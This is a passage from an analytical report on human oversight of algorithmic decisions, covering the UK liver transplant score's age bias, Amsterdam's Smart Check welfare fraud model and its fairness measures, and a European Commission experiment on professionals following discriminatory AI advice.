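Olive McGowan, NHSBT's chief nurse, told the BBC that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. A score that mostly measures need suits that aim. Attia's team acknowledged that death rates had evened out across age groups after the scheme began. Waiting times, however, had grown further apart. People can disagree about which gap matters more, as they did about fairness measures in Amsterdam. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, pointed out that any change to help one group would disadvantage another.

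The five-year limit is therefore a clear fault if the aim is to gain the most years of life, and a smaller one if the aim is to have the fewest people die waiting. Neither aim covers the quality of life that patients lose while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked NHSBT to include it. One patient told them that after a couple of years on the list, at 27 or younger, they had planned how to end their life if it got any worse. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting life-years for quality has the side effect of giving disabled people lower priority.

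### What surgeons could refuse

A surgeon can veto each offer. The policy makes the surgeon responsible for deciding whether to accept the liver, weighing its risks against those of waiting for another. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer.

Surgeons use this power often. In the scheme's first 90 months, NHSBT made 9,915 offers to named patients, excluding the pandemic months when it suspended such offers. Of these, 6,788 were for livers that surgeons eventually transplanted, but only 2,598 livers went to named patients on the ordinary adult lists. Even allowing for the livers that went to higher-priority patients, centres declined thousands of offers of livers that another patient later received, and one patient received 34 offers.

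A surgeon can refuse a liver but cannot change the ranking. An offer to a named patient is valid only for that patient, so a surgeon who thinks a 30-year-old in the next bed should have the liver cannot give it to them. If the surgeon refuses, the liver normally goes to the next person in the ranking, who may be in another city. Meredith found that doctors could not override her score and that there was no appeals process. The policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases outside its rules, but the rules do cover a young patient with a low score.

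Surgeons can also veto only the offers they receive. The harm to a younger patient is that no offer comes, so their surgeon has nothing to refuse. Surgeons could catch every unsuitable liver without preventing this harm.

Surgeons have some discretion outside the ranking. After seven named patients have turned down a liver because of the donor or organ, NHSBT offers it to all centres at once, and the centre that gets it chooses the patient. Centres also choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants from dead donors in the first 90 months. A centre can give one of these livers to a younger patient whom the score has passed over, but according to the policy they have about twice the risk of failing.

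NHSBT can change or suspend the ranking for the whole system, a power that a surgeon considering a single offer does not have. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, its medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group let centres consider an offered liver for any of their patients. In May 2023, after discussions with the monitoring committee, NHSBT set one input, whether a patient was in hospital, to zero in the model for patients without cancer.

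### What a display would have had to show

Suppose a surgeon's screen shows an offer for a 63-year-old with a score of 1,317. The inputs and the subtraction are correct, and the patient is likely to die soon without a transplant. Accepting the offer is a good decision for this patient. The surgeon has no reason to suspect a fault, because the fault lies in how the score compares this patient with others.

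Putting a younger patient's file beside it would help little if the screen showed only the scores. A score of 706 looks like a smaller benefit because it leaves out the missing decades. More detail about the inputs would not help either. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public information about the scheme focuses on its inputs, while the problem lies in what the formula predicts. The screen can show the calculation accurately and still not give enough information to judge it.

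An aggregate display could have exposed the age problem if it had shown median scores, offers, waiting times and deaths by age and disease severity, and compared the ages of people joining the list with the ages of people receiving livers. NHSBT's 90-month review contains part of this comparison. The median age of adults joining the ordinary list stayed between 54 and 56, while the mix of age groups receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly between periods. This shift does not prove unfairness, but it gives the committee a reason to look for the cause.

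Aggregate figures help only if someone chooses the right ones. Before the 2022 update, NHSBT's statisticians ran 14 simulations. Their main outcomes were deaths and removals by type of disease, the share of cancer patients at the top of the ranking, and total years of life. None of these showed results by age. A chart of average Transplant Benefit Scores would have been misleading, because the average leaves out the same years of life as the individual scores. A dashboard has to include a measure that the score does not define, such as waiting time or estimated lifetime gain.

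People could also find the fault without waiting for outcomes, as the patient group did in 2015 by reading the proposed definition. Meredith discovered the bias using a web app that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team had built to calculate the score. Trying different ages for one patient in such a tool reveals a pattern that a fixed screen doesn't show. A tester would have found the cancer error in the same way by changing only the diagnosis.

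### The review of 2025 and what followed

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme around autumn 2024. In their April 2025 response, the seven patient groups asked NHSBT to consider years gained beyond the five-year cap, reconsider the weight given to age and publish the calculation in a form patients could understand. They also asked whether the 2022 update had helped people with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues had suggested better data, or a constraint that would keep recipients' ages close to a distribution society had agreed on. They were less keen on removing age from the inputs, which they thought was easier to defend to the public but often ineffective against bias.

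NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients and charities at webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, later welcomed the review in its *NLOS* and endorsed the recommendations that addressed its members' disadvantage. By December the committee had finished, and NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about implausible results. The review has not yet replaced the Transplant Benefit Score. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which researchers at NHSBT published in July 2026, still describes the score as the way the scheme ranks patients on the ordinary list.

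## Fairness measures in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) scored applications for welfare benefits and picked out those that seemed to need investigation. The city's data scientists tested the model group by group before the city used it on anyone, whereas NHSBT's statisticians did not break their results down by age when they simulated changes to the liver score. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after a disappointing live trial.

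Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and published the tests and figures in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city shared its code, but privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' analyses itself. Such access is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found little evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave.

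Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that built risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Eileen Guo and Gabriel Geiger wrote for MIT Technology Review, describes how Amsterdam officials hoped to avoid a repeat.

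### How Smart Check selected applications

Normally, a caseworker reads each new application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to make the first selection instead of the caseworker, and to flag fewer people more accurately.

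The model used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached each score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If staff had applied it too readily to one group, the model could learn to do the same.

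People still had a case veto. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training on automation bias. These employees could correct individual flags, but they could not detect a fairness gap from single files.

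### The arguments before the pilot

Officials argued that the existing process already harmed people. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that when an investigation found nothing, the city might have "wrongly harassed" the applicant. Better selection would reduce such investigations and catch mistakes before they led to debts, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing these debts as the main aim. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

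In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk, and to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

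The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved the model because there was too much emotion about the benefits system and members feared another scandal. A more accurate model could reduce needless investigations, but it would still process every applicant's data, so the objection about proportionality would remain.

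Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fairness between broad groups could hide unfairness within them. A model might treat migrants and women fairly overall but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testers can check smaller groups, but the fewer people a group contains, the harder it is to tell discrimination from chance.

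A veto over individual decisions may not reassure people who reject the system itself. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### What the fairness measures count

A fraud model can flag someone who needs no investigation or miss someone who does. Fairness measures compare these errors between groups, but they divide them by different totals:

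- **Wrongful flagging** is the share flagged among people who need no investigation. Statisticians call it the false positive rate.
- **Detection** is the share flagged among people who do need investigation. When it is the same for every group, researchers say the model meets "equal opportunity".
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who do need investigation.

The table shows how the city's original model performed. Lighthouse Reports published the figures for flags and wrongful flags, and the detection rates and base rates can be calculated from them. A base rate is the share of a group that needs investigation, as judged by the city's investigators.

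| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| All applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongful flagging | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Detection | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. By that measure, it was biased against non-Dutch people. However, its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so someone who cared most about precision could say that it treated Dutch people worse. Both conclusions come from the same flags and investigators' judgements.

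The city judged fairness by the last row, which divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group. On this measure, the rate for non-Dutch applicants was only 29% higher. The gap is smaller than 70% because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their wrongful flags fell on a smaller part of the group. The city chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. It thought that using precision would focus too narrowly on efficiency.

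Another possible standard is to flag each group at the same rate, but an office can meet it without helping anyone. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) points out that, when base rates differ, a selection process can equalise acceptance rates by picking unqualified people from the minority group. A welfare office could similarly equalise its flag rates by investigating more Dutch applicants at random. More honest people would then be investigated, and no fewer migrants.

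### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a model has a detection rate of 60% and a precision of 50% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 300 people need investigation, and the model flags 180 of them. At 50% precision, it also flags 180 of the 700 who do not, or 25.7%. In the second group, 100 people need investigation. The model flags 60 of them and 60 of the other 900, or 6.7%. People who do not need investigation are almost four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though both groups have the same detection rate and precision.

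For a base rate p, the relationship is:

wrongful flagging = detection × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p).

If two groups have the same detection rate and precision but different base rates, their rates of wrongful flagging must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or detects nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores.

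The city could equalise wrongful flagging instead. If the first group's rate also fell to 6.7% while detection stayed at 60%, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would rise to 79%, compared with half in the other group. An investigator who knew this would have a reason to treat flags differently depending on the applicant's group.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it claims that, if base rates differ, reducing the gap in wrongful flagging must widen the gap in precision or in overall flagging. In the Amsterdam figures, a perfect model would have no gap in wrongful flagging or precision, and its gap in overall flagging would fall from 18.5 percentage points to 12.7, the difference in base rates. A better model can therefore narrow all three gaps. The only mathematical limit is that an imperfect model cannot equalise wrongful flagging, detection and precision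 at once when base rates differ.

Choosing between these fairness measures is a moral decision. Someone who thinks the worst harm is an unjustified home visit has a reason to equalise wrongful flagging across groups. Someone who thinks a flag should mean the same thing for everyone will prefer equal precision, and someone who worries about missed errors turning into debts may prefer equal detection. A dashboard can display all three gaps, but displaying them doesn't settle which harm matters most. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the city's many protocols had obscured such questions, including what counts as bias.

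The measures also share a weakness, because they all rely on investigators' judgments of who needed investigation. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the flags counted as correct in the table were wrong, and the model's precision for that group was lower than it appears.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

In the city's 2022 test, the first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who had roughly the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

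The data scientists tried to fix the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. For example, if 60 of a group's 100 past cases needed investigation, the designers can count each of those as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases. The group's weighted cases are then evenly split between those that needed investigation and those that did not, so the model is less likely to associate the group's characteristics with risk. Amsterdam gave less weight to non-Western applicants who needed investigation and more to those who did not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

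On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the precision gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in wrongful flagging between full-time parents and other people. The city missed the gap for parents because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

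The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. (The Algorithm Register entry dates it from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones. This bias was in the opposite direction from the original model's.

The journalists and the city disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing cases. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because the training data contained far more cases that needed investigation than the real population did. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain why the bias had reversed. The city says on Openresearch.amsterdam, its research website, that the model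 seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Accounts of the pilot's design also differ. Guo and Geiger describe a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process. Without caseworkers' independent choices on the same applications to compare with the model's, the city could not tell whether the model had become worse or the applicants had changed.

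The pilot's size may explain why the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time if the model treated both groups alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 220 women and 180 men, the gap would still be 22% but would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. An overseer therefore needs the dashboard to show the number of cases behind a gap as well as its size.

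### Why the city was able to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced he was ending the pilot. The city had required Smart Check to avoid unintentional discrimination, and he concluded that it could not meet this condition with certainty. Earlier that month, De Zwart had advised him and the council to stop the pilot. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024.

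This system veto was effective partly because the pilot was small and the old process was still available. The city didn't need an emergency replacement, as a hospital might if it switched off a tool its staff depended on. It had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, but had not yet reorganised its welfare service around the model.

The condition also required proof that the model was unbiased, so an inconclusive bias analysis was enough to end the project. Under a rule that required proof of discrimination, the same analysis would have let it continue. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink, the politician who made the final decision, had to defend it in public. He told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had continued with a biased algorithm.

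The veto came too late for anyone the model had wrongly sent to investigators during the pilot, when its flags had real consequences. The alderman could also act only on the gaps he knew about. If the model had treated men and women equally, and Dutch and non-Dutch people equally, its bias against parents might have gone unnoticed.

Certainty is also an impossible standard, because no finite number of applications can prove that a model never discriminates. A usable criterion must state how large a gap is acceptable and how confident the city needs to be that the true gap is smaller. In an October 2023 letter on Privacy-Web, the city's executive accepted the local Court of Audit's recommendation to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek. The executive also agreed with the auditors that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm.

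The city never held its caseworkers to the condition that ended Smart Check. When it stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Stopping the model left applicants better off only if the caseworkers did less harm than the model, and the disputed pilot results do not settle whether they did.

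The Participation Council asked the city to stop the project 20 months before the city did so, but it had no veto. The Amsterdam City Council (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the participation system was not working properly.

### Whether people understand fairness measures

Amsterdam had data scientists to calculate and interpret its figures, but many overseers and most of the people a system affects have no such help. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether ordinary people understand fairness measures. They expressed each measure as a rule for a hiring manager and asked participants what the rule allowed.

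In the first survey, 147 people in the United States learned about demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates between groups. They answered an average of 6.2 of nine questions correctly. The second survey assigned each of 349 people one of four fairness rules, and the average score was 53%. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would account for a fair part of that score. People with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. People scored lowest on the rule about qualified applicants who did not get an offer, 11 points below demographic parity.

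In the second survey, people who felt confident they could apply the rule scored no better than those who felt less confident. People who understood the rule less well tended to object to it less. Saha and colleagues worried that problems could persist because those who understand bias least are least likely to protest. But the correlation was only −0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people liked the rule. Understanding a rule may also make its drawbacks more obvious, in which case a lack of objections is weak evidence that people approve.

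Later research tools have shown users more measures at once. *EARN Fairness* (2024) explains eight measures to people without AI training and helps them choose the ones they prefer. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that the designers of earlier tools for non-experts had assumed, without testing it, that users understood the measures.

Verheyden and colleagues tested their own dashboard, FairAware, on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed how a job-matching system treated 10,000 invented candidates, some of whom the researchers had deliberately put at a disadvantage. For each group, it displayed four fairness measures and an overall score that combined them. Participants went through a tutorial, looked for the most disadvantaged group, set the importance of each measure and investigated the cause of a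 bias.

Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the tasks did better. But the median score on a test of how the measures and the dashboard worked was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Much of the test concerned FairAware's overall score, so someone with a low mark may still have understood the individual measures. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Participants' ratings of their own understanding depended on how familiar they already were with the measures, and did not match their test scores.

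People can therefore find the group with the worst numbers without understanding what the numbers mean. That may be enough to report a problem, but choosing between equal precision and equal wrongful flagging requires understanding the measures. A combined score makes that choice harder to see. In FairAware, users could raise a group's overall fairness score by giving less weight to the measures on which it did badly, without changing how the system treated anyone in the group.

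FairAware's users also had an advantage most reviewers lack, because they were looking for bias and the dashboard had already sorted the candidates into groups. A European Commission experiment on hiring and lending tested whether people deciding individual cases notice that a system is discriminatory.

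## The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, in which professionals chose whom to hire or lend to. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI system, and the researchers told them that it could lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as other professionals followed a system designed to be fair.

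### Applicants, systems and professionals

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. They measured how well applicants would work by giving them five minutes to add up sets of four numbers. The average applicant completed 61 sums. The researchers measured how reliably applicants would repay by asking how much they would return from a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. Applicants could return any amount, including nothing, and returned 108 points on average.

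The team used these results to train two systems for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, one system used the applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The other also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The report calls the first kind "fair" and the second "generic" or "discriminatory".

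The researchers first tried to build the fair systems by reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did, but they could not protect gender and nationality at the same time. They removed both inputs instead, which cut the lending system's measured accuracy from 92% to 85%. AI fairness experts at a later workshop doubted that leaving out such characteristics guarantees fairness. Income, for instance, can still carry information about gender.

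In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a discriminatory one. The dashboard listed six characteristics per applicant. Professionals with AI advice also saw a grade from −− to ++ for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. With the discriminatory system, a man could get a plus for his gender and a woman a minus.

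The researchers explained to each participant which kind of system they had and told them they could ignore it. They also tested people's understanding of the experiment and excluded those who failed, about a third of everyone who had started the survey. The remaining professionals probably understood their system better than many real overseers do.

The decisions had small but real consequences. Applicants earned a bonus only if someone chose them. Employers earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and lenders earned what the borrower repaid. The average bonus was €6.00 for employers and €4.40 for lenders. Nobody lost a job or a home loan, and no professional had to justify a choice to a manager or a rejected applicant.

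### How often people followed the advice

People followed the recommendations only about 55% of the time even when they were strongest, with one applicant's overall grade two levels above the other's. Tossing a coin would have matched the advice 50% of the time. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair system more often, but found no difference.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow either kind of system. Both are true, and together they make automation bias an unlikely explanation. These professionals rejected much of the advice, but they did not reject more of it when they knew the system was discriminatory.

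In signal detection terms, participants were very ready to refuse recommendations but had almost no sensitivity to discrimination. This reading is rough because many of the discriminatory system's recommendations would have been the same without gender and nationality. Refusing so often reduces the effect of a system's bias, since an applicant graded two levels lower still wins 45% of the time, but it reduces the effect of good advice equally.

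The good advice was worth having, as the average results of the chosen applicants show:

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Always following the discriminatory system | 119.8 | 64.8 |

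Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection would have, and access to a system did not improve their choices. The last two rows may overstate how well the systems perform, because the systems had learned from the same 528 applicants and the researchers did not test them on anyone else. The rows also show that discrimination was profitable. In hiring, the applicants chosen by the discriminatory system completed 3.6 more sums than those chosen by the fair system, worth about €0.62 to the employer, so a company that judged the two systems by results alone would have picked the discriminatory one.

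People sometimes follow advice more closely than they did in the JRC experiment. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, an AI vendor's summary of a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people, reports that participants copied the racial bias in an AI system's recommendations almost perfectly. The amount of bias that gets past a human reviewer therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the display, so the JRC's 55% should not be read as a general rate.

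### Effects on women and Italians

The professionals had biases of their own before they saw any applicants. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said nationality was. About 51% said they favoured men, and 60% said they favoured Germans.

Their choices did not quite match. People without AI picked a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. That is 4.2 percentage points above an even chance, a larger advantage than the 3.2 points an applicant gained from an interview score one level higher. People who suspected that the study was about discrimination may have leaned towards women. The report's coefficients also imply that German professionals picked an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals were close to even, at 51%.

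The professionals' preference for women disappeared when they used the fair system. Accounts of the discriminatory system's effect differ. The full report's main analysis finds that it also reduced gender discrimination, because its preference for men offset the professionals' preference for women. The report's executive summary and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describe a new bias against women. The accounts may differ because male professionals using the discriminatory system went from favouring women to favouring men, while female professionals changed less.

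The discriminatory system graded Germans higher, and people who used it chose fewer Italians. The report is inconsistent about whether German or Italian professionals changed more. The fair system did not change the German professionals' preference for Germans.

The researchers explain the difference by saying there was no significant overall nationality bias for the fair system to correct. That is true of the two countries' professionals combined, but the Germans did have a bias, and it persisted under the fair system. A system that omits nationality gives no reason to prefer an Italian. It only offers other grounds for choosing, which a person who already favours Germans can ignore.

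The team also tested a less obvious worry, raised by the economist T. A. Khan, that better information could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire the man unless the woman's work is at least 2 points better. A fair and accurate system reports the true figures, so the man gets the job. Without the system, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The team found no sign of this effect. People's stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three conditions.

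The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the professionals' oversight of the discriminatory system failed on nationality, and its result on gender was partly luck, because two opposite biases offset each other. If the system had favoured women, the same people might have ended up further from parity than either they or the system would have alone. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when they narrowed a racial gap in a system's recommendations.

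### Why the warning made no difference

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Many described their job as representing their employer. One banker asked whether he was supposed to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another participant said the decision to favour an applicant depended on company policy. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

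Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems, although 71% of professionals in the main experiment said their company had a diversity policy. A general policy may be of little use to a loan officer deciding whether to refuse a particular recommendation. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a system. They also wanted to know how earlier decisions had turned out, information that the experiment did not provide.

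Many participants trusted their own judgment of a whole person over a system that they thought just added up separate characteristics. The systems could in fact take combinations into account, such as an income that might mean one thing for a young applicant and another for someone near retirement. The researchers blame the misunderstanding on how they displayed the systems' explanations. They used LIME, a method that explains a complicated model's output by giving each input a positive or negative weight, which made the output look like a sum.

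These interviews are suggestive at best, because the participants were volunteers explaining choices made under different circumstances. In the main experiment, how much people said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. Professionals who used the discriminatory system rated it as fair as others rated the fair system, even though the researchers had told them what it did. Either they did not take in the warning, or they did not consider it unfair to use gender and nationality.

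Organisational pressure cannot be the whole explanation either, because people treated the two systems alike even though the experiment had no boss and no company policy. In a real bank or personnel department, a manager could push reviewers towards more discrimination or less.

### How many cases it takes to notice a bias

Unlike most overseers, the JRC's professionals knew about the bias because the researchers had told them, and the dashboard showed them a grade for gender and nationality in every case. If a system discriminates through stand-ins such as postcode or employment gaps, an overseer has to infer the bias from the pattern of its recommendations.

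Suppose a hiring system chooses between an equally qualified man and woman, and an overseer thinks it equally likely that the system is fair or that it recommends the man 60% of the time. The overseer then sees it recommend a man. A biased system would do this 60% of the time and a fair one 50%, so the odds of bias rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The overseer's estimate of the probability of bias should rise from 50% to about 55%, then fall to just under 50% if the next recommendation is for a woman.

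Seeing 12 cases, as each JRC participant did, helps only a little. The biased system would recommend the man at least eight times in 44% of such batches, but a fair system would do so in 19%. An overseer who flagged a system at eight or more such recommendations would miss the bias more often than not, and would wrongly flag about one fair system in five.

The next table gives the approximate number of pairs an overseer would need in order to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias, while accusing a fair system only 5% of the time. For a true preference p, the number is

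n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

| How often the system recommends the man | Pairs needed | Time at 10 pairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 54.2% | 1,110 | 2 years |
| 60% | 194 | 19 weeks |
| 70% | 47 | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 20 | 2 weeks |

The first row is for a bias as large as the professionals' own preference for women. That preference was only just statistically significant by the usual test, even though the JRC had 5,520 choices from people without AI.

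Real overseers would need more cases than this, because the calculation assumes that the two applicants in each pair are equally good and that the overseer keeps a perfect count. When applicants differ in experience and education, each recommendation has an innocent explanation. Few people keep a count, and those who rely on memory may remember the cases that fit what they already believed.

An organisation can detect bias much faster by pooling cases from many reviewers. About 93 reviewers with 12 mixed pairs each would produce enough data to detect the smallest bias in the table, though no single reviewer's cases would be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring final decisions as well as the system's recommendations, since a fair system can still lead to unfair decisions. They also recommend reviewing cases where people overrule the system. If the JRC's German professionals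 had worked for one bank, the bank could have seen from its records that they passed over Italians with or without the fair system's advice.

### Accuracy, explanations and confidence

The JRC's finding that people with AI did worse than the AI alone fits a wider pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when that was the AI and better when it was the person. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The JRC's professionals chose no better than chance, so they had no such basis for deciding which advice to refuse.

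The meta-analysis mostly concerns performance, so it does not settle whether people should review decisions with moral stakes. A bank could reasonably accept slightly worse predictions to reduce discrimination, but the professionals in the JRC's experiment lost accuracy without reliably making fairer decisions.

Designers often try to help overseers by showing why the system made a recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, which does not help overseers catch errors. The JRC experiment cannot show whether its explanations had the same effect, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. It does show that seeing a system count being a woman or an Italian against an applicant was not enough to make people discount its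 advice.

Showing the system's confidence has worked somewhat better. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that it helped people match their trust to the system's reliability in each case. It did not make people's decisions more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little that the system didn't already know. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many experiments and found no reliable benefit from either explanations or confidence displays.

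A confidence display would be even less useful against discrimination. It shows how likely the system's prediction is to be correct, and using nationality can make predictions of repayment more accurate. The JRC's discriminatory systems were more accurate than its fair ones, so accurate confidence figures might have made them look more trustworthy.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had more success in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they also liked them least, which gives an organisation a reason to drop them. Deciding first also doesn't remove the reviewer's own preferences, which is a problem for preventing discrimination, since the German professionals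 who worked without AI favoured Germans too.

Checking more cases does not make up for not knowing where to look for errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and then look for its likely mistakes, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers recorded which approaches participants found helpful but did not compare how many errors each approach caught. An overseer who concentrates on borderline grades could also fail to notice that the system consistently marks one group of students down by a point.

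## A danger score and police discretion in Spain

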